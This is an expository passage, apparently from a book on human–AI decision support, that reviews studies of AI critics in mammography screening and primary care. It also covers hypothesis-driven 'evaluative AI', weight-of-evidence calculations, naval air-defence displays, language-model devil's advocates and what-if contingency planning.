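In the German breast screening programme for women aged 50 to 69, two radiologists independently read each woman's mammograms. If either sees something suspicious, at least three radiologists discuss the case in a consensus conference and decide whether to recall her for more tests. The PRAIM study (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*) examined the use of an AI system at 12 screening sites between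 July 2021 and February 2023.

The system includes a critic called the safety net. A radiologist first reads the images and records a verdict. She sees an alert only if she marked the images as unsuspicious but the AI rates them as highly suspicious. The alert marks the suspect area, and the program prompts her to accept or reject the suggestion. The table shows the safety net's results in the 260,739 examinations in which at least one radiologist used the system.

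| Stage | Examinations | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| AI rated the images highly suspicious | 3,959 | 1.5% |
| Alert appeared | 2,233 | 56% |
| Radiologist accepted it | 1,077 | 48% |
| Woman recalled for tests | 541 | 50% |
| Cancer confirmed | 204 | 38% |

An alert appeared in fewer than one in a hundred examinations, and about one in eleven alerts led to a cancer diagnosis. The radiologist had presumably already flagged most of the other examinations that the AI rated highly suspicious.

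The German radiologists accepted nearly half of the alerts, while the veterinary radiologists had revised only about a twentieth of their conflicting answers. Several differences between the systems could explain this. The safety net interrupted radiologists only when the AI's assessment differed strongly from theirs, marked a place to look, and prompted them to respond. Accepting an alert was also a smaller step than reversing a diagnosis, because colleagues discussed the case before anyone recalled the woman. The veterinary radiologists had to look through flags on 33 findings, with no prompt to respond to any one of them.

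The 204 cancers were 12 per cent of those found in the AI group. A radiologist had marked each of these scans normal before the alert appeared, so her unaided judgement is on record. But a second radiologist also read each scan and would have caught some of these cancers anyway. The 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected are harder to assess. A woman who is not recalled usually has no further tests until her next screening, so a missed cancer would not show up at once.

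Eisemann and colleagues estimated the effect of the whole system by comparing the AI group with 201,079 women whose radiologists had not used AI. With AI, screening found an estimated 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6 per cent (confidence interval 5.7 to 30.8). The recall rate was about the same in both groups.

This estimate depends heavily on statistical adjustment. Radiologists chose when to use the AI system, and the examinations they read with it included more scans that the AI classified as normal. The unadjusted rates were closer together, at 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000. The researchers adjusted for who read each scan and for the AI's rating, and several other methods of adjustment gave similar results. A real effect is therefore likely, but a randomized trial would give stronger evidence.

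The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the safety net either, because the system also tagged more than half of all scans as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. This shows radiologists the machine's answer before they judge the scan, so it could cause omission errors. Among scans the AI rated normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 examinations in the AI group and 25 in 107,164 in the other group, where nobody saw the tags. The rate was a little over half as high where the tags were visible. There were few cancers, and radiologists chose when to use the system, so the difference may mean nothing, but it is what one would expect if radiologists looked less carefully at scans tagged as normal.

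A simpler arrangement avoids this problem. Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023), in *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading*, added an AI as an extra reader to the standard double reading, and radiologists reviewed the cases it flagged. These reviews found 0.7 to 1.6 additional cancers per 1,000 cases, a range that includes the German estimate. The comparison is also easier to interpret, because the ordinary double reading had not led to a recall for any of the additional cancers.

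Finding more cancers does not necessarily make women healthier. The German study found one additional cancer per 1,000 women, but about 60% of that increase was ductal carcinoma in situ, in which abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts. Some of these cases would never become dangerous. The increase in invasive cancers was smaller, and chance could explain it. Early treatment may save some of these women and put others through unnecessary surgery. Researchers would have to follow them for years to learn how often each happens.

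### Fewer errors in Kenyan clinics' notes

AI Consult, the language-model critic with green, yellow and red signals, works on a similar principle in Penda Health's clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without it. Independent physicians assessed visits for errors, and clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. These are relative reductions, so clinicians with AI Consult made about 84 diagnostic errors for every 100 made in ordinary care.

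*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2026), a conference abstract on the study, reports that the researchers randomized the clinicians in blocks, which keeps the groups similar in size. Random assignment makes it more reasonable to credit the tool with the difference. But staff of Penda and OpenAI, which developed the tool, were among the study's authors, and *Editor's Pick*, a note on the study from the University of California, San Francisco, names OpenAI as the funder.

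A more basic problem is that the reviewing physicians relied on clinicians' notes, the same notes that AI Consult comments on. Suppose a clinician listens to a child's chest but doesn't record it. A comment from the AI may prompt him to add a line, which removes an apparent error without changing the child's care. If he hadn't listened, the comment may prompt him to do so, which could matter a great deal. Both changes would reduce the error count equally.

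Other studies of written plans have this limitation too. In *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), 250 physicians wrote treatment strategies for difficult cases. The strategies scored 66 out of 100 when physicians used an AI aid, 61 when they used a reference tool with the same knowledge base, and 53 when they had no help. The shared knowledge base suggests that the aid's advantage over the reference tool came from more than extra information. But the score measures how fully a strategy covers requirements that experts had listed, and no patient received treatment based on one. The experiment also didn't compare advice given before a physician's first judgment with advice given after it.

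### Whether the patients did better

A later trial at Penda Health, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), followed patients after they left the clinic. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who are clinicians with a three-year diploma, to work with or without AI Consult. Between April and July 2025, the officers saw 9,691 trial patients at 16 clinics. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

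Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 per cent) whose clinicians had the tool and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0 per cent) whose clinicians did not. The adjusted odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant, with a confidence interval from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher.

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI Consult, but the adjusted odds were lower. The researchers randomized clinicians, not patients, and the two groups of clinicians saw very different numbers of patients at each clinic. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other, while another contributed 90 and 585. If some clinics have sicker patients, the raw rates partly reflect differences between clinics. The adjustment corrects for this, but the adjusted result was not statistically significant, and even a significant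 result should be interpreted cautiously if adjustment changes its direction.

The clinicians' records did improve. Experts who did not know which clinicians had used AI reviewed 2,000 visits, and the adjusted odds of an appropriate diagnosis and of an appropriate treatment plan were each about 70 per cent higher with the tool. The typical consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, and patients were equally satisfied. Antibiotics cost about 15 US cents less per patient with AI Consult. Yet clinicians with the tool were no more likely to use antibiotics correctly or to diagnose high blood pressure, and they identified slightly fewer people as at risk of diabetes.

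Better decisions might fail to produce healthier patients for several reasons. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's authors, said in the University of Birmingham press statement *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many illnesses in primary care get better by themselves, so even much better reasoning may change few outcomes. The clinicians also didn't take all of the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts and rated 92 per cent of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only about a fifth. Some of the improvement may also have been only in the notes.

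The trial is the strongest evidence so far on whether this critic improves health in ordinary use, because it used random assignment and measured patient outcomes. Like the first AIDA experiment, it can't show whether critiquing works better than recommending, because the comparison group had no aid. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool's true effect lies between 13 fewer treatment failures and one more per 1,000 patients. A benefit near the favourable end would be well worth the tool's running cost of about four US cents per patient. Hospital admissions and deaths were too rare to compare usefully, affecting 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the other. Detecting a modest difference in such events would take more than 100,000 patients, and the researchers decided not to extend the trial.

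## Showing alternative options and interpretations

A critic can suggest alternatives as well as point out errors. In the drug case, the program suggested an alternative option, which was to prescribe doxycycline instead of clarithromycin. A critic can also suggest alternative interpretations, which are other explanations of what is going on. The doctor has assumed that her patient has a bacterial infection, and his lack of improvement after four days of amoxicillin may mean that the bacteria resist that drug. But a virus could also explain it, or heart failure may be causing his shortness of breath.

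### What is going on, and what to do about it

If the man has heart failure, no antibiotic will treat it. Comparing clarithromycin with doxycycline more carefully would only help the doctor choose between two drugs the man doesn't need. A critic that checks prescriptions might well pass either one, because nothing is wrong with them as prescriptions. When an interpretation is mistaken, the actions that are still useful are mostly those that gather information, such as a chest X-ray, or that make sense whichever interpretation is right.

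Two disasters in the Persian Gulf show how much can depend on the interpretation. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) describes them as opposite misreadings of an approaching aircraft. In 1987 the commander of the USS *Stark* held his fire because he judged that an aircraft was no threat, and it attacked his ship. In 1988 the commander of the USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking aircraft and shot it down, killing everyone aboard. Five people in the *Vincennes*'s combat information centre, each looking at a separate display, had reported that the aircraft was descending, although the ship's data tapes later showed that it was climbing. The team had three minutes and 40 seconds to decide. A list of other ways to respond to an attack would have been of little use to them, because the aircraft was not attacking.

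Navy officers spend much of their effort on interpretation. Hutchins and colleagues report an analysis of 14 real incidents involving commanders of Aegis cruisers, the *Vincennes*'s class of ship. Of the 183 decisions identified, 103 were about what was happening and 80 about what to do. In about 87 per cent of the decisions about what was happening, the officers recognised a familiar pattern. In the rest, they had to construct a story to account for conflicting or missing facts. Once they had settled on an interpretation, they usually knew how to respond, and they compared several courses of action in only 5 per cent of cases. An aid that lists courses of action would therefore have addressed a step these officers rarely took.

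Of the 80 decisions about what to do, though, only 20 were meant as a final response, and 14 were meant to obtain more information. An operator who doubts an interpretation can often act to test it.

### Miller's proposal

The best-known recent case for aids that help people test interpretations is Tim Miller's *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). Miller, a computer scientist then at the University of Melbourne, contrasts two imaginary friends. Bluster always tells you what to do and then gives reasons. Prudence asks what you are considering, gives the evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you raise. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they would prefer, only three chose Bluster. But Buçinca's experiment showed that people don't always prefer what helps them.

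Miller likens most explanations of a program's advice to those of Bluster, his imaginary adviser who recommends an answer and then defends it. They give the evidence for the recommended answer and the reasons why others are wrong, so a doctor who suspects a different disease learns nothing in its favour. Making her wait for the recommendation, or answer first, doesn't fix this, because the explanation she eventually gets still supports only the program's answer.

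Miller calls the alternative "evaluative AI". It is a hypothesis-driven aid, one that shows evidence for and against the possibilities an operator wants to examine, without recommending one. His example is a program that helps a doctor diagnose a mark on the skin:

1. The program starts with seven possible diagnoses and highlights the three it considers likely: melanoma, basal cell carcinoma (a common and slower-growing skin cancer) and actinic keratosis (a rough patch caused by sun damage). It may withhold their probabilities, so that the doctor doesn't fix on the highest.
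2. The doctor chooses which diagnosis to examine.
3. If she picks basal cell carcinoma, the program lists what supports it, including the mark's colour, its scarring and the fact that it sometimes bleeds. It also lists what counts against it: an asymmetric shape, itching and a recent change of colour.
4. She can examine the other diagnoses in the same way or compare any two of them, and then makes the diagnosis herself.

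Miller based this sequence on research into how experts think. According to Gary Klein and colleagues, experienced people intuitively arrive at a few likely explanations and then look for facts that support or contradict each one. The aid helps only with the checking. Miller also cites a 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists by Jenny Rudolph. Trainees who fixed on one explanation did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. Trainees who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it did best. This suggests that testing the leading explanation well is more useful than listing more possibilities.

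The aid in this example still makes an important judgment when it narrows the list. If it doesn't highlight the right diagnosis, a busy doctor may never examine that diagnosis, which would be an omission error much like those Skitka's students made. A wider list makes this less likely but gives her more to read. Miller acknowledges that the approach will probably take more mental effort than a recommendation, and that people who ignore recommendations may ignore evidence too. He recommends it for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, when the person is accountable and has time to explore.

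### Weight of evidence

A program that lists evidence for and against a possibility needs some way to decide which is which, and how strong it is. One method comes from the statistician I. J. Good. The weight of evidence that a fact *e* gives to a hypothesis *h* is

weight of evidence = log [ *P*(*e* | *h*) / *P*(*e* | not *h*) ]

The top of the fraction is the probability of seeing the fact if the hypothesis is true, and the bottom is the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. If the fact is equally likely either way, the fraction is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the fact is not evidence for or against the hypothesis. The weight is positive when the fact supports the hypothesis and negative when it counts against it.

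Suppose that one in four of the suspicious marks a clinic sees is a basal cell carcinoma. The odds before any examination are then 1 to 3. Suppose also that 60 per cent of these cancers bleed, compared with 20 per cent of the other marks. The ratio is 0.6/0.2, or 3. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, says to multiply the odds by this ratio:

(1/3) × (0.6/0.2) = 1

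A mark that bleeds therefore has even odds, or a 50 per cent probability, of being a basal cell carcinoma. Taking natural logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The starting log odds are −1.1, bleeding adds 1.1, and the total is 0, which means even odds.

Suppose the mark also itches, which happens with 10 per cent of these cancers and 40 per cent of the other marks. Itching is a quarter as common with the cancer, so the odds of cancer fall from 1 to 1 to 1 to 4, and the probability falls from 50 to 20 per cent. A doctor can see how much each fact changed the probability and leave out any she distrusts. These figures are invented, but a program can estimate real ones from past cases.

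The sums can mislead in two ways. A hypothesis can have a positive weight and still be improbable. If only one mark in 100 were a basal cell carcinoma, bleeding would raise its probability to 3 per cent, yet a screen that showed only the weights would look the same as before. Adding weights also assumes that each fact is independent of the others once we know whether the hypothesis is true. If every mark that bleeds also forms a scab, the scab is no additional evidence. A program that counted both would multiply the odds by 3 twice and report a probability of 75 per cent instead of the correct 50.

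Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) used this method to build a hypothesis-driven aid in *Towards the New XAI*. They suggest that people should also judge how important each fact is. For example, a program might give a large weight to thick hair around a mark because the two happened to appear together in its training data. A doctor who knows the hair is irrelevant should disregard it.

### House prices

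Le and colleagues tested the aid with 302 people recruited online. Each person saw 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, with six facts about each, such as its age, location and quality of construction. They divided 100 points among low, medium and high prices according to how likely each seemed. The researchers chose six houses that the AI priced correctly and six that it got wrong.

One group saw the AI's answer and the weights of evidence for it. Another saw the same weights without the answer. The hypothesis-driven group saw the weights of evidence for all three price ranges, also without an answer.

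| | AI's answer with its evidence | Evidence for the AI's answer, answer hidden | Evidence for all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the AI when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Average time | 17.9 min | 18.6 min | 18.1 min |

The Brier score measures accuracy and confidence together. It is the average squared gap between the probability people gave that their answer was right and the outcome, counted as 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The hypothesis-driven group had significantly better scores than both of the others and took no longer. They over-relied on the AI much less than the people who saw its answer, but under-relied on it slightly more.

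The improvement was small in absolute terms, and no group did very well. A person who put 50 points on one answer for every house would have scored 0.25 whichever answers she chose, which is better than any group's average. The experiment also had no group working without the AI, so it can't show that the evidence was better than no help.

The AI was wrong half the time, which also makes showing all the evidence look better than it might with a more accurate AI. Compared with giving a recommendation, showing all the evidence cut agreement with the AI's wrong answers by about 21 percentage points but raised disagreement with its right ones by about 7. If those effects stayed the same with a better AI, showing all the evidence would do more harm than good once the AI was wrong in fewer than about 24 per cent of cases. This calculation assumes that everyone who avoided the AI's wrong answer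 found the right one, which favours showing the evidence.

In a second experiment, 95 other people explained their choices in writing. Those who saw the evidence for all three prices relied on it more often than the other groups did, and some noticed when two prices had similar support. One wrote that both medium and low "could be viable". Someone who sees only the evidence for one answer can't easily tell that another is nearly as well supported.

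But the evidence could also mislead. For one house, every weight favoured a medium price and there was strong evidence against a high one. Everybody chose medium, but the actual price was high. The program's prediction depends on the same weights, so people can make the same mistake even when the prediction is hidden. Someone who looks for the column with the most support will often arrive at the hidden recommendation.

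### A less favourable result

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no such improvement. In this experiment, 375 people in Germany used 20 facts, such as age, education and working hours, to estimate how likely each of four individuals was to earn more than the median income. Participants earned a bonus of up to £6 for more accurate estimates. One group had no AI, and people in the evaluative group could choose whether to open the evidence for and against.

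Brier scores averaged 0.200 for people working alone, 0.173 for those who saw only a recommendation, 0.185 for those who saw only the evidence and 0.201 for those who saw both. The evaluative group had the worst average, 0.230, but the differences among the five groups were not statistically significant. Each person made only four estimates, so the scores were bound to vary a good deal by chance. The evaluative group took about 52 seconds per estimate, compared with 41 for people working alone.

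One possible reason is that people didn't engage with the evidence. Only 57 of the 91 people in the evaluative group (63 per cent) opened both sides for every individual, usually within seconds of each other. When Kornowicz asked how people had reached their estimates, 92 per cent of those working alone mentioned at least one fact about the individuals, compared with 55 per cent of the evaluative group. The evaluative group seems to have done less of the reasoning themselves, although this kind of aid is supposed to encourage it.

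The task may also have been a poor fit for the approach. There were only two possible answers, that an income was above the median or that it wasn't, so evidence against one was evidence for the other and there was no third explanation to overlook. The AI classified 15 of the 20 individuals in the test set correctly. This 25 per cent error rate is close to the point at which the house-price results would predict no benefit, but the two experiments differed in too many ways for the comparison to be reliable.

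Neither experiment tested the situation Miller had in mind, in which experts make decisions they are responsible for. In *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026) followed a Norwegian hospital project that came closer. Over 18 months, a team developed a program that predicts a baby's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. The developers struggled to satisfy the clinicians with technical explanations, but succeeded with a simple graph of the prediction that clinicians could check against their own assessment of the child. The study involved only three clinicians and nine babies, and it examined trust rather than accuracy. It suggests that experts will examine evidence when it fits the way they already work, though they could still reach the wrong conclusion.

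### The same accuracy with different mistakes

The kind of mistake people make can change while their accuracy stays the same. Woods distinguished two things when he analysed how people filter a machine's solutions, and signal detection theory measures both. Sensitivity is how well a person tells real signals from false ones, and the threshold, or criterion, is how much evidence she requires before reporting a signal.

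Both measures come from two rates. The hit rate, *H*, is the share of real signals a person reports. The false-alarm rate, *F*, is the share of cases without a signal in which she reports one anyway. The function *Z* converts each rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes about 1 and 16 per cent about −1. Then

sensitivity: *d′* = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*)

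threshold: *c* = −½ [*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)]

Take three invented police analysts who decide whether a suspect matches the evidence. Half of the suspects they see are guilty.

| Analyst | Guilty suspects matched | Innocent suspects matched | *d′* | *c* | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50% | 16% | 1 | 0.5 | 67% |
| Neutral | 69% | 31% | 1 | 0 | 69% |
| Lenient | 84% | 50% | 1 | −0.5 | 67% |

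The strict and lenient analysts are equally accurate and equally good at telling guilt from innocence. But the lenient one accuses half of the innocent suspects, about three times as many as the strict one.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, used these measures to compare recommendations with hypothesis-driven help. Their 290 British participants judged whether a given theme linked some of the words in a set of 16, which included misleading words that seemed to fit. An AI with 70 per cent accuracy gave some people a yes-or-no recommendation, with or without an explanation. Others got no recommendation but could explore the evidence and its uncertainty, and another group got both a recommendation and the tools for exploring alternatives. A control group worked alone. Everyone did ten puzzles with feedback and then ten without.

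Overall accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups, but the threshold did. Compared with the control group, it was 0.19 lower for people who got a recommendation and 0.34 lower for those who also got an explanation. Both of these groups lowered it further between the practice and test puzzles. The threshold was 0.09 lower for people who explored the evidence without a recommendation, but chance could explain that difference. They took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for people who got only a recommendation.

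The group given both a recommendation and the exploration tools still had a threshold 0.21 lower than the control group's, so the tools didn't undo the recommendation's effect. Listing alternatives beside the machine's preferred answer may therefore give little of the benefit of leaving that answer out. The threshold shifted more with an explanation, which fits the earlier finding that reasons for an answer can make people more willing to accept it.

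Benk and Miller call the shift a "hidden bias", but whether it is harmful depends on where people started. The control group was very cautious, with a threshold of about 1.16, so the people who got recommendations were still stricter than neutral. If missing a theme is as bad as imagining one, a move towards neutral could be an improvement. For a police analyst, it could mean more false accusations. The contrast between the two kinds of aid is also uncertain. Only the recommendation group differed clearly from the control group, but the gap of 0.10 between the recommendation and hypothesis-driven groups is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates.

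Miller also co-authored both studies whose results favoured his proposal, while Kornowicz, working separately, found no benefit. The participants in all three studies were members of the public. So far, showing evidence for several possibilities seems to reduce the influence of a machine's answer more reliably than it improves decisions.

### The Navy's air-defence displays

The US Navy built a similar aid nearly thirty years before Miller's paper. After the *Stark* and *Vincennes* disasters, it set up a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). One result was a prototype for the commanding officer and the tactical action officer, who decide whether a warship should fire.

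The researchers first watched experienced officers work through simulated incidents with existing equipment. The officers mixed up aircraft numbers, forgot whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and kept their first assessment of a threat despite new information. To detect a descent, an officer had to remember an earlier altitude and subtract the current one, often while following several other aircraft.

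The prototype therefore drew each aircraft's recent altitude and distance as a line on a graph, along with the range of its weapons and the ship's. An officer could see at a glance whether it was climbing, the fact that the *Vincennes*'s crew had got wrong. This part of the display supported rapid recognition. Another part, called "basis for assessment", was for cases where the facts conflicted. Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, explain that it sorted the information about an aircraft under three headings for each hypothesis, such as threat or non-threat:

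- the evidence that supports the hypothesis
- the evidence against it
- the assumptions an officer would have to make in order to accept it

Miller's skin-cancer example has no equivalent of the list of assumptions. If an unidentified aircraft flies towards the ship and doesn't answer the radio, the officer may have to assume that it carries a weapon to treat it as a threat, or that its radio is broken or on another frequency to treat it as harmless. Once he sees the assumption written down, he can look for a way to check it, perhaps by sending a friendly aircraft to investigate. The list also shows which evidence is missing, whereas a list of pros and cons can include only what somebody has observed.

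The prototype displayed its own assessment of whether an aircraft was a threat, so it wasn't purely hypothesis-driven. Its "response manager" showed the actions that the ship's orders called for against an approaching aircraft, with the earliest and latest point at which each would work. This display was closer to a checklist than to a set of alternatives, which suited officers who seldom compared courses of action.

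In *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) tested an early version of the system with eight expert Navy teams. Each team worked through four simulated peacekeeping missions near a coast, two with its usual displays alone and two with the prototype added. The missions involved many aircraft and ships in a short time, some with highly ambiguous intentions.

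At set points, the researchers asked each team which aircraft and ships mattered most, then compared the answers with those of five independent experts. Teams with the prototype identified significantly more of the critical ones early and midway through the missions. By the end, the difference had disappeared, perhaps because the dangers had become obvious. Teams with the prototype were also significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats, and they exchanged fewer messages about basic data. The prototype made no difference to how often teams issued warnings or aimed targeting radar at aircraft. Some of the experts thought this was a poor measure, since a commander who understands the situation may have good reason not to provoke anyone.

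The eight teams were real specialists doing a realistic version of their job, and each served as its own comparison, which partly makes up for the small number. But the prototype also improved the layout, graphs and reminders, and Morrison and colleagues didn't have the resources to test the parts separately, so nobody knows how much the lists of evidence and assumptions contributed. The officers spent most of their time with the prototype on the displays for quick recognition. They rated "basis for assessment" highly for avoiding attacks on friendly or neutral aircraft, but the published results don't include a count of such attacks. The study compared the prototype with the Navy's existing displays, not with an aid that recommended whether to fire.

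### Appointed objectors

An older way to bring out another interpretation is to appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against whatever the group favours. A language model can play this part cheaply and as often as users want. Unlike a hypothesis-driven aid, a devil's advocate presents only the case against the favoured view, and would have argued against any other view just as readily.

Suppose a colleague objects to 60 per cent of bad plans and 20 per cent of good ones. Her objection triples the odds that a plan is bad, even before she gives her reasons. An appointed objector objects to every plan, good or bad, so the likelihood ratio is 1, the weight of evidence is 0, and the objection alone is no evidence about the plan. Only the content of the objection can give the group a good reason to change its mind, for instance if it includes a fact they had overlooked.

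Experiments with human groups suggest that people respond differently to sincere and role-played dissent. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and two colleagues compared people who really held a minority view with people who played devil's advocate. Genuine dissent stimulated the rest of the group's thinking more. People may discount an argument when they know the speaker doesn't believe it, or they may feel they have done their duty just by listening to it.

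A language model has no settled view of the plan, so its objections can't be sincere, but they may still be useful when the group's favoured answer comes from another machine. Chiang, Lu and colleagues tested this in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024). Groups made decisions with advice from an AI while a language model argued against either that advice or the majority's opinion. They found some evidence that groups relied on the AI more appropriately when the model challenged the AI's recommendation. An objection that nobody holds can apparently affect a decision, at least when it gives people a reason to re-examine advice they might otherwise have accepted. But a model can argue as fluently against a right recommendation as against a wrong one, so the group still has to judge whether the recommendation is right.

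## What-if tests and contingency plans

An objection to a plan is more useful when the operator can find out how much it matters. Suppose a colleague warns that the gap between two storms may close before an aircraft flies through it. That could delay the flight by a few minutes or force it to land at another airport. In a what-if test, the operator changes an assumption behind her plan and a computer works out the consequences. The computer needs a model of the situation, but it doesn't have to choose a plan.

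### Finding the assumption a plan depends on

In this invented example, an airline dispatcher has to get a flight past a line of thunderstorms with a gap in it. Plan A sends the flight through the gap, which delays it by 10 minutes if the gap stays open as forecast. If the gap closes, the aircraft has to land elsewhere and wait, which delays it by 100 minutes. Plan B goes around the storms and delays the flight by 20 minutes either way. For simplicity, the example compares the plans only on delay and assumes the crew never enters a storm.

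The dispatcher prefers plan A and tests it:

1. She adds 20 knots of headwind. The delay rises to 12 minutes for plan A and 23 for plan B, so A is still better.
2. She assumes a queue at the destination. Both flights arrive later by the same amount, which doesn't affect the choice.
3. She moves the storms 30 miles closer together. The gap closes, plan A now costs 100 minutes, and B is far better.

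Only the third change reverses her choice, so she should spend her remaining time on the storms and not on the wind. If *q* is the chance that the gap closes, the average delay with plan A is

10(1 − *q*) + 100*q* = 10 + 90*q*

This is less than 20 minutes only while *q* is below 1 in 9, or about 11 per cent. The dispatcher only has to judge whether the chance is above or below that figure. The flight planner that treated forecasts as certain had in effect set *q* to zero, which makes plan A always look better. An average is a sensible guide for an airline that makes this choice hundreds of times, but someone who faces it once and couldn't survive the bad outcome might choose B even when *q* is small.

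Changing one assumption at a time can mislead when several tend to change together. If the storms travel faster than forecast, the wind forecast is probably wrong too. *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025) describes what-if tools that let clinicians alter a patient's data and see how the predicted risk changes, and warns designers about such links. Heart rate often rises with blood pressure, for example, so a test that raises only one may describe a combination that few patients have.

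One expert quoted there wanted to vary a patient's drugs and doses to see the effect on blood pressure. That requires a model of what the drugs do. A program that has only learned which facts tend to occur together may associate taking three blood-pressure drugs with higher readings than taking one, because doctors give more drugs to sicker people. If the clinician adds a drug on the screen, the program could predict that the patient will get worse.

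### A trigger, a checkpoint and a prepared alternative

Suppose the dispatcher thinks the chance of the gap closing is between 1 in 20 and 1 in 3. The break-even point of 1 in 9 falls inside that range, so the test hasn't settled the choice. She could look for a better forecast, or she could change the plan so that a wrong forecast does less damage.

A contingency plan states in advance what will be done instead if a named condition occurs. That condition is the trigger. The plan also needs a checkpoint, which is a time or place at which somebody looks for the trigger, and an alternative that will still be available then. In this case, the crew will examine the radar at a navigation point 15 minutes before the storms. If the gap is narrower than 40 miles, they will turn and go around, using extra fuel that the dispatcher has loaded for the purpose. Turning at that point brings the total delay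 to 30 minutes, so the average for plan A becomes

10(1 − *q*) + 30*q* = 10 + 20*q*

Plan A is now better than B until *q* reaches 1 in 2.

| Chance that the gap closes | Plan A | Plan A with checkpoint | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 14.5 min | 11 min | 20 min |
| 1 in 9 | 20 min | 12.2 min | 20 min |
| 1 in 3 | 40 min | 16.7 min | 20 min |
| 1 in 2 | 55 min | 20 min | 20 min |

The dispatcher can choose plan A with the checkpoint without narrowing her estimate, because it beats B across her whole range.

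These figures assume that the crew always reads the situation correctly. If they instead miss one closing gap in five and turn away from one open gap in ten, the average delay is 12 minutes when the gap stays open and 44 when it closes. Plan A is then better only up to a 1 in 4 chance of the gap closing, which is below the dispatcher's highest estimate of 1 in 3. A what-if aid that ignored mistakes at the checkpoint would make the contingency plan look safer than it is.

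The position of the checkpoint matters too. Far from the storms, the crew can turn away easily but can't yet tell how the gap will change, and by the time they are close enough to see it clearly, they may have no easy way out. An aid could calculate the latest point at which the alternative still works, as the Navy's response manager did for defensive actions.

Agreeing on the trigger figure and writing it down before departure can also leave less to argue about in flight. A crew already heading for the gap may find reasons to think it is wide enough, just as the naval officers in simulations held on to their first assessment of a threat. The airline could also use a computer to monitor the gap and sound an alarm, but then the crew might stop looking, as Skitka's students did with their gauges. It would be safer for the crew to check the radar at the navigation point whether or not an alarm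 has sounded.

### Who should do the planning

Designers often try to work out for the operator what should trigger a contingency plan. In high-risk industrial plants, they prepare automatic responses and written procedures for the faults they expect. In *Decision Support in Supervisory Control*, Jens Rasmussen and L. P. Goodstein (1985) argued against trying to make this planning more and more complete, because it restricts operators' initiative and some faults will still be unforeseen. They wanted designers to give operators access to the models and calculations behind the design, so that operators could work out a response using what they know about the plant's present condition.

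An airline might plan ahead with a fixed rule against gaps narrower than 40 miles. The rule can't account for a closed runway at the usual diversion airport, but a dispatcher who can rerun the calculation can enter the closure. But an operator with 30 seconds to act has no time to explore a model, and a response prepared earlier may be her best hope. What-if testing is most useful before the pressure begins, when she can still prepare that response herself.

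In *Designing for Situation Awareness* (2012), Mica Endsley and Debra Jones describe contingency planning as one way people manage uncertainty. A person can look for more information, but she can also accept the uncertainty and prepare for an outcome she doesn't expect. This suggests that a forecast display should show more than the most likely outcome, since she can't prepare for a possibility it leaves out.

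In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain divided this kind of work between a person and a computer. The U.S. Navy was designing a version of the Tomahawk missile that controllers could redirect in flight, with up to 128 missiles in one strike. When a new target appears, somebody has to find the missiles with enough fuel and the right warhead, then choose among them. Cummings and Guerlain gave the search to the computer because the task follows fixed rules and would overwhelm a person. They used little automation for comparing the options and predicting the consequences.

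Their reason was that a controller may know something the program doesn't. For example, an intelligence agency might expect another target to appear soon, and using the nearest missile now could leave none within reach of it. They tested a paper mock-up on 64 engineering students, with and without suggested solutions, and found a potential for automation bias and no dependable benefit from more automation. They did not test a third possibility, a what-if aid, which would let the controller enter the expected target and see which missiles could still reach it after each choice.

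### What-if questions in use

Language models have made it easier to build what-if tools for problems that have no agreed equations. *WhatIf* (2026) describes a system that simulates large numbers of people with language models so that policy experts can try out a plan. The experts used it to explore alternatives together and investigate behaviour that surprised them, rather than to pick one best plan. They gave it an average usability score of 70.7 out of 100, but using it may not have improved their plans. The simulated people may also respond to a policy quite differently from real people.

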